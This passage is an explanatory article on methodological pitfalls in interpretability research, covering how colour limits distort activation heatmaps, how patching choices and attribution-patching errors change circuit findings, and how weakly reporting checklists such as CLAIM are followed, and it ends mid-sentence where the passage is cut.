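In Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, one figure prints the activations of a single feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the feature responds only to "is". On five other prompts, it responds to several short words, most strongly to a "the" that comes just before "capital". The table scales four of these activations in three ways:

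| Token | Activation | Limit: highest in the passage | Limit: highest in all six passages | Limit: fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" in the Dallas prompt | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| "is" in "The capital city of Texas is Austin" | 26.3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| "as" in a sentence defining a capital | 17.0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| "the" before "capital" in the same sentence | 62.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

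When each passage has its own colour limit, "is" appears in full colour in the Dallas prompt, and a reader would take the feature for a detector of that word. The same token is almost blank when all six passages share one limit. Birardi and Paulo conclude from the wider set that the feature promotes "capital" as the next token.

Existing tools set colour limits differently. SHAP's text plot, according to a copy of its code on Hugging Face, scales the colours by the largest absolute value in the sample, so each passage has its own limit. Penzai's text-colouring function, *text_on_color*, sets the upper limit to 1 by default. Its default palette is diverging but becomes sequential if the user supplies a lower limit, so setting that limit to 0 changes both the scale and the palette.

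A limit for each feature makes passages comparable, but the limit depends on which passages the researchers searched for the highest activation. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing learned features, one feature's page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens. The page for a feature of a larger model draws on 24,576, and the page for a GPT-2 small feature draws on 12,288 from a different text collection. If a larger search found an activation of 126 for the feature in the table, every colour in the fourth column would be half as strong.

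Readers don't need to know the limit if the display prints the activation values. A dashboard by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, prints the raw activation for each token, such as 4.68, 3.17 and 0.305 for three tokens in one passage.

A feature's written label can also confuse readers. One of Neuronpedia's automatic labelling methods, *np_max-act-logits*, uses the 24 tokens around the feature's highest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. The label therefore describes the feature at its strongest. If a display scales each passage separately, readers may apply that label to an activation a twentieth as strong.

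### When a few activations flatten the picture

Language models often produce extremely large activations at a few positions, typically at the marker that begins the text. Suppose the marker had an activation of 2,000 in the sentence that defines a capital. The strongest word, at 62.9, would get 3% of full colour and the others less than 2%, so the sentence would look blank.

Percentile clipping is less reliable here than for photographs, because one per cent of a 128-token passage is only about one token. Clipping at the 99th percentile would handle one outlier but not two. Researchers can instead leave out the marker, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *ADAG* when computing how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation. This is sensible if the marker gives the reader no information about the text, but two studies will produce quite different heatmaps if only one leaves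 it out.

### Activation patching and its heatmaps

Researchers use activation patching to test whether an activation affects the output. They replace the activation with its value from another input that differs in a controlled way. The clean input might be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted input might replace "Dallas" with "Chicago".

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score of a component e as

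$$S(e) = Y\big(x,\, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - Y\big(x,\, M_e(x)\big)$$

where x is the clean input, x_corr the corrupted one, M_e(x) the component's activation on x, and Y(x, m) a measure of the output when the model reads x with the component's activation set to m.

In the usual heatmap, each row is a layer and each column is a token position. To fill a cell, the researcher replaces the model's whole internal state at that layer and position. The Dallas prompt has eight words and Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so the map takes 208 patched runs if each word is one token.

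Part of the pattern in a patching map is the same for every model. Before the first layer, the two inputs differ only at the word the researcher changed, so only that column can have an effect. After the last layer, the model reads its prediction from the final position, so only the last column can have an effect. Patching either cell transfers the full difference between the two inputs. The strong cells therefore always lead from the changed word to the last word. Readers learn about the model from the layers where the effect moves between positions and from the positions it passes through. Two maps can look alike overall but differ in these details.

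Those two cells also tend to set the colour limit. If the full difference is 6, a cell in the middle that scores 0.5 is shown at about 8% of full colour.

### Choices behind a patching score

Researchers can patch in either direction. Méloux and colleagues put corrupted activations into the clean run, and they note that several widely used circuit-finding methods do the reverse. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe activation patching as restoring clean activations in a corrupted run. The two directions can give opposite answers. Suppose two components, a and b, both have the value 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one:

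| Output | Corrupt a in the clean run | Restore a in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b): either component is enough | stays at 1, score 0 | rises from 0 to 1, score 1 |
| min(a, b): both are needed | falls from 1 to 0, score −1 | stays at 0, score 0 |

Corrupting a component has no effect if the model has a backup for it, and restoring a component alone has no effect if it works only in combination with another. A blank cell in a patching map can therefore mean either that the component plays no part or that the researcher patched in the direction that doesn't reveal its role.

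The corrupted input determines which information the patch removes. Replacing "Dallas" with "Chicago" changes the state but still names a city, whereas replacing it with a random word removes both pieces of information. Some researchers instead add random noise to the model's representation of the input. Méloux and colleagues varied the noise strength from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and found that the set of important components changed with it.

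Patching scores also depend on the output measure. Common choices are the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, the difference between their probabilities, and the log-probability of the right answer. Suppose only two answers are possible. If a patch lowers the logit difference from 6 to 4, the probability of the right answer falls by 0.016. If another patch lowers the logit difference from 1 to −1, the probability falls by 0.46. The two patches have the same effect on the logit difference, but the second has about 30 times the effect on the probability.

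Measuring log-probability instead of logit difference also changes which components appear important. If the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John", a component that promotes names in general raises the log-probability of "Mary" but leaves the logit difference between the two names unchanged.

### Attribution patching and where it fails

Exact patching is slow because every component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the scores at once from a gradient. If a component has the activation a and the patch would change it by δ, the true effect on the output measure M and the estimate are

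$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a) \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at its initial rate. For the earlier function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the output changes by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. The estimate is a rise of 5 if the patch moves x from 0 to 1, but a drop of only 0.034 if it moves x from 1 to 0.

Zhang and Wang set out to find when the error is large. They write it as

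$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Some earlier corrections considered only the curve in the patched component's own response. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with the local curvature (r = 0.04). A correction based on the local curvature gave errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction. The error mostly comes from how later layers react to the patch.

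They therefore compute the term with H for the whole network, which takes one extra backward pass, and add it to the estimate. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. To measure the error, they took the five components with the largest true effects and divided the average error by the range of true scores. The tasks in the table are indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and recall of facts:

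| Model | Task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for IOI, except that a single step overshoots on Pythia-410M. A single corrected step also overshoots for f when x moves from 0 to 1, giving −7.5, while five give 0.79. On factual recall, the error stays around half of the range or more even after correction. Factual recall itself may not be the cause, because the tasks also used different corrupted inputs. Zhang and Wang swapped names for IOI but inserted a random token for facts.

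Errors of this size can change which components a study reports. In GPT-2, one attention head (a unit that moves information between token positions) ranked 7th for IOI by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a study that used attribution patching and kept the top 20 heads would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

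Zhang and Wang also offer a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The warning score is useful for choosing which components to recheck, but a flag is weak evidence that a published estimate is wrong.

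### From scores to circuits

In many studies, researchers then select a circuit, a small part of the model that they consider responsible for a behaviour. They often score the model's edges (the connections between components), average each edge's score over a set of inputs, and keep the edges with the highest averages. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Patching all of them exactly takes about 65,000 runs for each input, so researchers usually use edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient estimate to edges. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, much as Integrated Gradients does.

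Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change when the data or the settings change. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The three tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement ("The books on the table" should lead to a plural verb), and Greater-Than, where the model must complete a range of years with a later year.

Their main test was the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one at random, allowing repeats, found a circuit with EAP-IG on each, and computed the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. They also tried fresh datasets from the same generator and paraphrased prompts, except for agreement, where they did not paraphrase. The table gives the average overlap for the eight combinations with published figures:

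| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
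| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share half of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under the bootstrap as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one combination reaches it.

Surprisingly, resampling the same prompts (the bootstrap) changes the circuits more than paraphrasing them does. On the five combinations that have figures for all three tests, the average overlap is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The overall averages reported by Méloux and colleagues understate the gap between the bootstrap and paraphrases, because the bootstrap average includes the agreement task and the paraphrase average does not. They suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more stable.

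A circuit can be stable and still match the full model poorly. Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model. On the agreement task in the two Llama models, the bootstrap circuits overlapped by 0.66 and 0.69 but had errors of 0.80 and 0.75. The Greater-Than circuits in the same models overlapped far less and had errors of 0.21.

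To trace the instability, Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for GPT-2 small. An edge's score typically varied from one input to the next by about half its average. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds noise. Averaging over many inputs removes most of this noise from each score. If the variation equals the average, a mean over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of about 3% of that average. But because the selection step either keeps or drops each edge, small errors can still change whether an edge close to the cut-off is kept.

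### Changing the settings instead of the data

Méloux and colleagues then kept the data fixed and changed three settings: the estimator, how they aggregated the scores over inputs (sum or median), and what they put in place of an activation. "Patching" uses the value from the corrupted input and "mean" uses an average activation. The table shows the results for the instruction-trained Llama model. For each task, the first number is the overlap with a reference circuit, the median of the seven, and the circuit error is in brackets:

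| Estimator, aggregation, replacement | Greater-Than | IOI | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, patching | 0.42 (0.20) | 0.29 (0.69) | 0.54 (0.76) |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, patching | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.13 (0.69) | 0.53 (0.76) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, patching | 0.09 (0.20) | 1.00 (0.69) | 0.84 (0.75) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean | 1.00 (0.19) | 0.18 (0.72) | 0.96 (0.73) |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, mean by position | 0.30 (0.41) | 1.00 (0.82) | 0.81 (0.73) |
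| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, patching | 0.57 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.69) | 1.00 (0.75) |
| Gradient at the two endpoints only, sum, patching | 0.42 (0.20) | 0.07 (0.69) | 0.58 (0.76) |

For Greater-Than, changing the replacement from "mean" to "patching" lowers the overlap from 1.00 to 0.57. Also changing the aggregation from sum to median lowers it to 0.09. The circuits have 28 and 10 edges, so an overlap of 0.09 means they share only three.

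The IOI circuits have only 3 to 12 edges, so a single shared edge can change their overlap substantially. The lowest overlap, 0.07, is between circuits of 6 and 9 edges that share one edge. If they had shared two, it would have been 0.15.

Two of the IOI settings produced the same six edges, but their errors were 0.69 and 0.82. The difference presumably comes from what replaced the rest of the model when the circuit ran. A circuit's error therefore depends on both its edges and the replacement, so errors from two studies are comparable only if both used the same replacement.

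In a further experiment on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the settings together and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the methods consistently excluded most of the model. But just 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most common, from one of the last layers to the output, appeared in 92%. This suggests that the circuits share a small stable core while their other edges vary. A single overlap figure can't show this pattern because it counts every edge equally.

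### Where the variation comes from

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) divides the variation into three kinds and gives each a different explanation.

The paper that introduces CEAP attributes part of the variation under resampling to how EAP-IG computes its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient along the path by the total change in the activation. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds the products. Suppose an activation rises by 9 while the gradient is 1, and then by 1 while the gradient is 5. EAP-IG gives 10 × 3 = 30, but the output changes by 9 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 14, which is the CEAP score.

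Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across the sets at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more. Better estimates can therefore reduce the instability, but the CEAP circuits still differed between sets.

Rephrasing is harder to deal with because it can change which circuit is found. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the agreement task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups, each corresponding to a set of templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in another model and in the other two tasks. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase the task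 in countless ways.

Méloux and colleagues found that circuits overlapped by 0.80 under paraphrasing, which this result seems to contradict. But they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts, and did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, where Wu and colleagues found the sharpest split.

Wu and colleagues consider the variation in quality from one prompt to the next mostly harmless. They measure quality by unfaithfulness:

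$$U = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}} \right|$$

where Q is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and the clean input. Suppose the circuit is off by 0.1 on two prompts. If the model's own change is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.4, U is 0.2. If the model's change is 0.005 and the circuit's is 0.105, U is 20. One prompt in their experiments did reach a value of about 20, and the extreme values generally came from prompts on which the model's own change was close to zero.

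In patching heatmaps, researchers sometimes divide each score by the full difference in output between the original and corrupted inputs. If that difference is small, the scores in every cell can look very large. Printing the difference next to the map would show readers when this has happened.

### Can several circuits all be right?

Two circuits with little overlap may both be correct. In the max(a, b) example, a alone reproduces the output and so does b alone, yet the two circuits have an overlap of 0. Models may well have such backups. Researchers call a circuit non-identifiable if no amount of data could single it out.

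Méloux and colleagues point out that their results are consistent with a behaviour having several valid circuits but don't prove it, because noise also makes circuits differ. Their circuit errors help to separate the two explanations. For Greater-Than, six of the seven settings gave errors of 0.19 or 0.20 with overlaps as low as 0.09, as one would expect if several circuits reproduced the behaviour about equally well. Even so, each of these circuits disagreed with the model on about a fifth of the inputs. For IOI and agreement, the errors were 0.69 or more, and circuits that fail on most inputs can't count as valid descriptions of the behaviour.

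The results of Wu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that a model handles two phrasings of the same task through different parts. Each circuit would then be correct only for its own phrasing, and the studies would disagree only because researchers named both circuits after the whole task.

Overlap alone can't distinguish between these cases. Researchers could instead run each circuit on the other study's prompts, replacing the excluded parts in the same way. If both circuits reproduce the model's answers on both sets of prompts, their low overlap is no reason to reject either. If each works only on its own prompts, the studies have described different behaviours.

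### Attribution graphs and pruning

An attribution graph shows how a model reaches its output on a single prompt. Its nodes are input tokens, internal units and possible output tokens, and its edges show how much one node contributes to another.

Research groups build circuit graphs from different kinds of internal units. Birardi and Paulo use learned features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate some of the model's layers with features that are mostly inactive. Arora and colleagues use the model's own neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses pieces of the model's weights. Two graphs of the same prompt may therefore have no internal nodes in common.

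Even a short prompt gives a graph with hundreds or thousands of nodes, so researchers prune it by keeping the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence. If three nodes have 40%, 20% and 10% of the influence and 30 others have 1% each, a 70% threshold keeps 3 nodes and a 95% threshold keeps 28.

Real graphs vary as widely. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt has 1,182 features. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) shows a graph with 42 features for the same prompt and model, made with a threshold of 40% and a different type of transcoder.

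### Grouping features into supernodes

The pruned graph is usually still too large to read, so researchers combine features with similar roles into supernodes. A diagram for the Dallas prompt might have supernodes called "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin", the last for features that promote "Austin" as the next token. Traditionally, a researcher forms the groups by hand after looking at the passages where each feature responds most and the output tokens it promotes. This can take one to two hours for each graph. Three methods published in 2026 automate the work:

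| Method | What makes two features similar | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting (Birardi and Paulo) | Same role and same name, based on responses to a few related prompts | Swapping facts inside the model; comparison with a human grouping |
| ADAG (Arora and colleagues) | Similar contributions from input tokens and to output tokens | Comparison with standard clustering; switching off clusters |
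| Language-model annotation (Patel and colleagues) | A language model judges that their written descriptions belong together | Matching descriptions to features and passages; comparison with human groupings |

Probe prompting groups features into supernodes using fixed rules. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into the supernode "Texas". A feature in a later layer that peaks on words such as "is" or "the" takes its name from the content word next to them, as in "say capital". Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds in these rules on pilot graphs and did not test how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds.

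To test the groups, they suppressed the supernodes for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model named the second state's capital instead. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. That rate is for the best of several combinations of supernodes and strengths, but random sets of features did far worse even when their best result was also used. On a dataset about painters, only 18.9% of the swaps worked.

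ADAG describes each neuron by two lists for every prompt: how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. It compares two neurons' lists by cosine similarity, sets negative similarities to zero and combines the input and output similarities with a harmonic mean. Two neurons must match in both respects to count as similar. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.5. Spectral clustering then sorts the neurons into groups, and the researchers choose the number of groups.

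Arora and colleagues compared this with standard algorithms on the same neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 64 clusters and prompts about state capitals. The size variation is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean:

| Algorithm | Size variation | Silhouette | Pairs in a cluster with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| k-means | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
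| Hierarchical, Ward linkage | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Spectral, Gaussian similarity | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

One algorithm sorts the neurons into fairly even groups, while another puts the same neurons into a few giant clusters. The comparison somewhat favours ADAG, because the silhouette score uses the same kind of similarity that ADAG clusters on, and ADAG's harmonic mean is designed to separate opposite effects.

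The intervention test is more independent. The model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas prompt. When Arora and colleagues switched off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. A language model writes a description of each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes, then sorts the descriptions into groups, called supernodes. The method ignores the features' layers and how the features influence each other. On 100 prompts that required an intermediate step, such as finding a state before its capital, it found a supernode for that step in 97. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

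### Comparing groupings on the same graph

Birardi and Paulo compared their grouping of features in the Dallas graph with a human one. The human grouping had 21 features in five supernodes, while theirs had 458 in eight. Their larger groups accounted for 53% of the influence from input to output, compared with 30% for the human groups.

They then tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about the other 49 states, using their own method to form the supernodes for those states in both cases. The answer changed for 40 states with their own groups for Dallas and for 38 with the human groups. This difference is too small to favor either grouping, but the result shows that two groupings that look very different as diagrams can work almost equally well in an intervention.

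Patel and colleagues compared their automated groupings with human ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick out its member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automated groups built from the 50 most influential features, which made them roughly similar in size to the human groups. In the other test, the model had to pick out the passages that activated the supernode's features, and it scored 81.8% for human groups and 81.7% for automated ones.

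The passage test is fairer, because the automated method groups features by their written descriptions and so has an advantage in a test that also uses them. Neither test measures whether the two groupings put the same features together.

These three papers mainly compare their groupings with human groupings, random ones or standard clustering algorithms, not with the results of each other's methods. Birardi and Paulo explain that the field has no standard automated grouping to compare against. The methods could well group the same features differently. For example, probe prompting would put a feature that peaks on "Texas" and promotes "Austin" in the "Texas" group, but ADAG could separate it from other features that peak on "Texas" and promote different words.

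A direct comparison would start from a single pruned graph, since the adjusted Rand index needs both groupings to cover the same items. It would also need a rule for features that a method leaves out. Of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph, Birardi and Paulo's method left out 724 and the human grouping left out nearly all. Counting the omitted features as one large group would make them dominate the result, while dropping every feature that either grouping omitted would leave at most 21.

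## Reporting rules and shared practices

Readers could correct for many of the differences between heatmaps if papers listed the settings behind them. Several groups have therefore drawn up lists of what researchers should report. The one that comes closest to the problems described so far is a ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026. It has three blocks, covering the question, the method and the evidence:

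| Item | Block | What researchers should state |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Question | The model and its training data, the exact output explained, the input, and whether the scores describe one input or many |
| R2 | Question | What counts as an input feature, how features are grouped, and the display transform |
| R3 | Question | The baseline, or the distribution of baselines and the number drawn |
| R4 | Method | What an absent feature means, or how the method perturbs the input |
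| R5 | Method | The path and number of steps, or how the method samples combinations of features |
| R6 | Method | Which mathematical guarantees hold, such as scores adding up to a known total |
| R7 | Method | Approximation error, number of samples, seeds and variation between runs |
| R8 | Evidence | The result of at least one test with random weights or shuffled labels |
| R9 | Evidence | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
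| R10 | Evidence | Known problems that may apply, such as correlated features |

Sarpong and Commey propose the checklist, but the field has not agreed on it as a standard. It would settle some of the earlier puzzles. For example, scores of (0, 1) for the function x₁x₂ could come from a different baseline or a different path, and readers could tell which from R3 and R5 together.

### Item R2 and the display

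One sentence of R2 covers the display transform. Researchers should state whether they kept the scores' signs or took absolute values, and whether they normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured the scores.

Reporting only whether each step was applied does not give readers enough information to redraw a figure. A paper could describe a map as "clipped and normalised" whether it used Captum's default or clipped at the 99th percentile of pixels. For the 1,000-pixel map used earlier, Captum's default gives five bright dots, and clipping at the 99th percentile gives 100 bright pixels.

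To redraw the map, a reader also needs to know the numerical settings, the order of the steps, the rule for combining colour channels, and whether the limits came from one map or a set of maps.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with two short examples, and both have gaps. One applies Integrated Gradients to an image classifier. It specifies the output (the logit of the predicted class), the baseline (a copy of the image blurred with σ = 30 pixels), the number of steps (200) and the integration error (below 1%). The entry for R2 is only "pixel-level attribution", which leaves out the display transform. The example also reports an insertion score of 0.74 without specifying what replaces the missing pixels, although the survey warns that this choice strongly affects the score.

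The other example applies TreeSHAP to a credit-risk model with 14 input features, using 1,000 rows of the training data as the reference. It reports exact computation with no sampling error, which is true for those 1,000 rows, but another draw could give different scores, as Hwang and colleagues found for SHAP. The example also gives a measure of faithfulness but not the measure of stability that R9 requires. If the people who wrote a checklist can leave gaps like these, reviewers can't rely on a completed one without checking it.

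### What the ten items leave out

Sarpong and Commey name the conservation rule as one of the five choices that define an attribution method, but none of the ten items covers it. An appendix adds the propagation rule for methods such as LRP and the target layer for methods such as Grad-CAM. A researcher who follows only the ten items could omit both.

The checklist has no item for clustering, so a study can follow it without reporting the distance measure, the linkage or the number of clusters. R9 requires a metric but not its settings, such as the threshold or the form of the annotation. The checklist also omits software versions, the colour map, the overlay weight and how the researchers picked the images they show.

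The checklist also excludes mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal computations, because that work doesn't produce one score per input feature. A similar list for patching maps and circuits would need to include at least the patch direction, the corrupted input, the output measure, the estimator and the pruning threshold. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers studying circuits also resample their data and routinely report how stable the circuits are.

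### Cards that describe methods

An earlier proposal documents each attribution method once, instead of documenting every study that uses it. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Cards*, reviewed 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations of them. They identified ten attributes that people should consider when choosing a method:

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism, dependence on user settings, need for access to the model's internals, computing cost, how directly a non-expert can understand the result |
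| Sensitivity | Response to changes in the input, the target label and the model |
| Perceptibility | How few unnecessary features the map highlights, and whether what people see matches the scores |

A card summarises the method, shows an example output and collects published test results for the last two groups. The last attribute is the most closely related to how a heatmap is displayed, and one test for it checks whether a feature's brightness is proportional to its importance. Clipping breaks this proportion for any method, so the result depends on the figure as well as the method.

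Cards and checklists therefore serve different purposes. A card can include a warning that Integrated Gradients depends heavily on its baseline, but only the researchers can report which baseline they used in a study. Cards are less work for authors because one card covers every paper that uses the method, but someone has to update it as new evaluations appear.

Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, including machine-learning researchers, a computational biologist and a radiologist. The eight who had used attribution methods had chosen them largely because they were popular. With the cards, participants could pick a method that suited their priorities within minutes, but the interviews did not test whether using the cards made their maps more accurate or easier to compare.

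### Guidelines for medical imaging

Medical imaging has the most established reporting rules that cover heatmaps. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) is the current version of a guideline first published in 2020. A panel of 72 clinicians, scientists, editors and statisticians reviewed its 44 items in two survey rounds. Authors mark each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give the page where they address it.

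Under item 31, which covers explanations, authors should describe the method, give the parameters they used to generate the results, and explain how they validated the method. A strict reviewer might count colour limits among the parameters, but the item doesn't mention scaling or colour.

CLAIM is much more specific about the model's input images. Under item 9, authors should state whether they normalised, resampled, rescaled or thresholded the data and whether they changed the bit depth or the display window. The same wording would work well for heatmaps. Other items cover software versions and public code, which would let a reader look up many of the missing settings.

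Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a card for explanations in medical devices. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, but the card is not agency policy. Its first part describes the method, the software version, the intended users and the known limits. Its second part reports four qualities:

- consistency, or how little the map changes when the image changes slightly
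- plausibility, or how well the map matches what experts would mark
- fidelity, or how well it reflects the model's workings
- usefulness, or whether it helps people do the task

They tried the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion. The similarity between heatmaps varied notably when they changed the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. A radiology team would want to know this before comparing maps from two hospitals with different scanners.

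The card sets no pass marks because Lago and colleagues think each application needs its own. They do want methods to pass a plausibility test before anyone tests fidelity, but this could rule out a method whose maps developers need to see. They acknowledge that a map highlighting patient information in the background of a scan would score badly on plausibility but could still correctly reveal a flawed classifier.

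### How many papers follow the rules

The best evidence comes from audits of medical papers. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines item-by-item assessments of 421 studies, which reported a median of 68% of the items that applied to them. Item 31, on explanation methods, was among 11 items that at least half of the papers failed to report. The finding for item 31 may overstate the problem, because the 2020 version of the checklist had no standard "not applicable" box and some assessors may have marked down papers that didn't use any explanation method.

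An overall score can hide this gap. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of dental imaging studies, found average compliance of 73.3%, but only one of the studies reported its explainability methods.

Public code is rare too. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies and found that 17.5% provided code. Of the 193 that validated their explanations, 10 relied on quantitative metrics alone.

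None of these audits recorded whether papers state their colour limits, clipping or rule for combining channels. CLAIM has no item for these details, and Fotopoulos collected data on methods, validation and code but not on display. No other audit seems to cover them, so nobody knows how often papers omit them.

Some papers report these details well. In three sentences, *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* states that the researchers did not normalise or rescale the values of their Grad-CAM maps, names the interpolation used to enlarge the maps, and explains that the analysis leaves out misclassified scans.

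### Whether checklists change practice

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is weak. The 421-study audit found higher compliance in papers published after CLAIM than in earlier ones (P = 0.004), but the number of items reported did not differ significantly (P = 0.153). Among the later papers, compliance showed no trend by year. If the guideline were gradually changing habits, reporting would probably keep improving as more authors heard about it. The higher compliance could reflect a single jump in 2020 or a general improvement unrelated to CLAIM.

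Reporting of item 31 increased between 1997 and 2024, but the audit lists no clear increase after 2020. Much of the earlier rise may reflect the spread of attribution methods, since researchers in 2005 had few to report. Reporting of data preprocessing, the item most like a display transform, became less common after CLAIM appeared.

Authors often mention a checklist without completing it. According to the European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*, 12 of 118 papers provided a completed CLAIM checklist, while 70 only mentioned some kind of adherence. When reviewers checked the completed checklists, an average of 81% of the claims were valid.

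Papers in higher-ranked journals complied more often, perhaps because the editing is stricter or because different authors publish there. Radiology journals rarely require AI-specific guidelines. A journal could test whether such a requirement helps by requiring a heatmap checklist for a random half of its submissions and asking an outside team to redraw the figures. No one appears to have done this, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist is too recent for a before-and-after comparison.

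### Rewriting a caption

A paper can follow a reporting checklist and still omit details of how its heatmaps were made. *Automated Identification of Accessory Mental Foramen Using Cone-Beam Computed Tomography*, which followed CLAIM and includes the completed checklist, uses Grad-CAM to explain networks that look for a small extra opening in the jawbone. It names the layer and the output (the score before softmax), and states that the maps were enlarged by bilinear interpolation and min-max scaled. But it describes the colours only as "a perceptual colourmap with fixed transparency", without naming the colour map or giving the transparency.

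Many captions give far less. Here is an invented but typical one:

> Integrated Gradients heatmaps for three chest X-rays. Warmer colours show regions that were more important for the model's decision.

A second team would have to guess the output (logit or probability), the baseline (black, blurred or average), how the researchers handled signs (kept, removed or positive values only), whether they set the color limits for each map or for the whole set, and whether they clipped the scores. With only these options, 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 different figures would fit the caption.

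A more useful version, also with invented numbers, might read:

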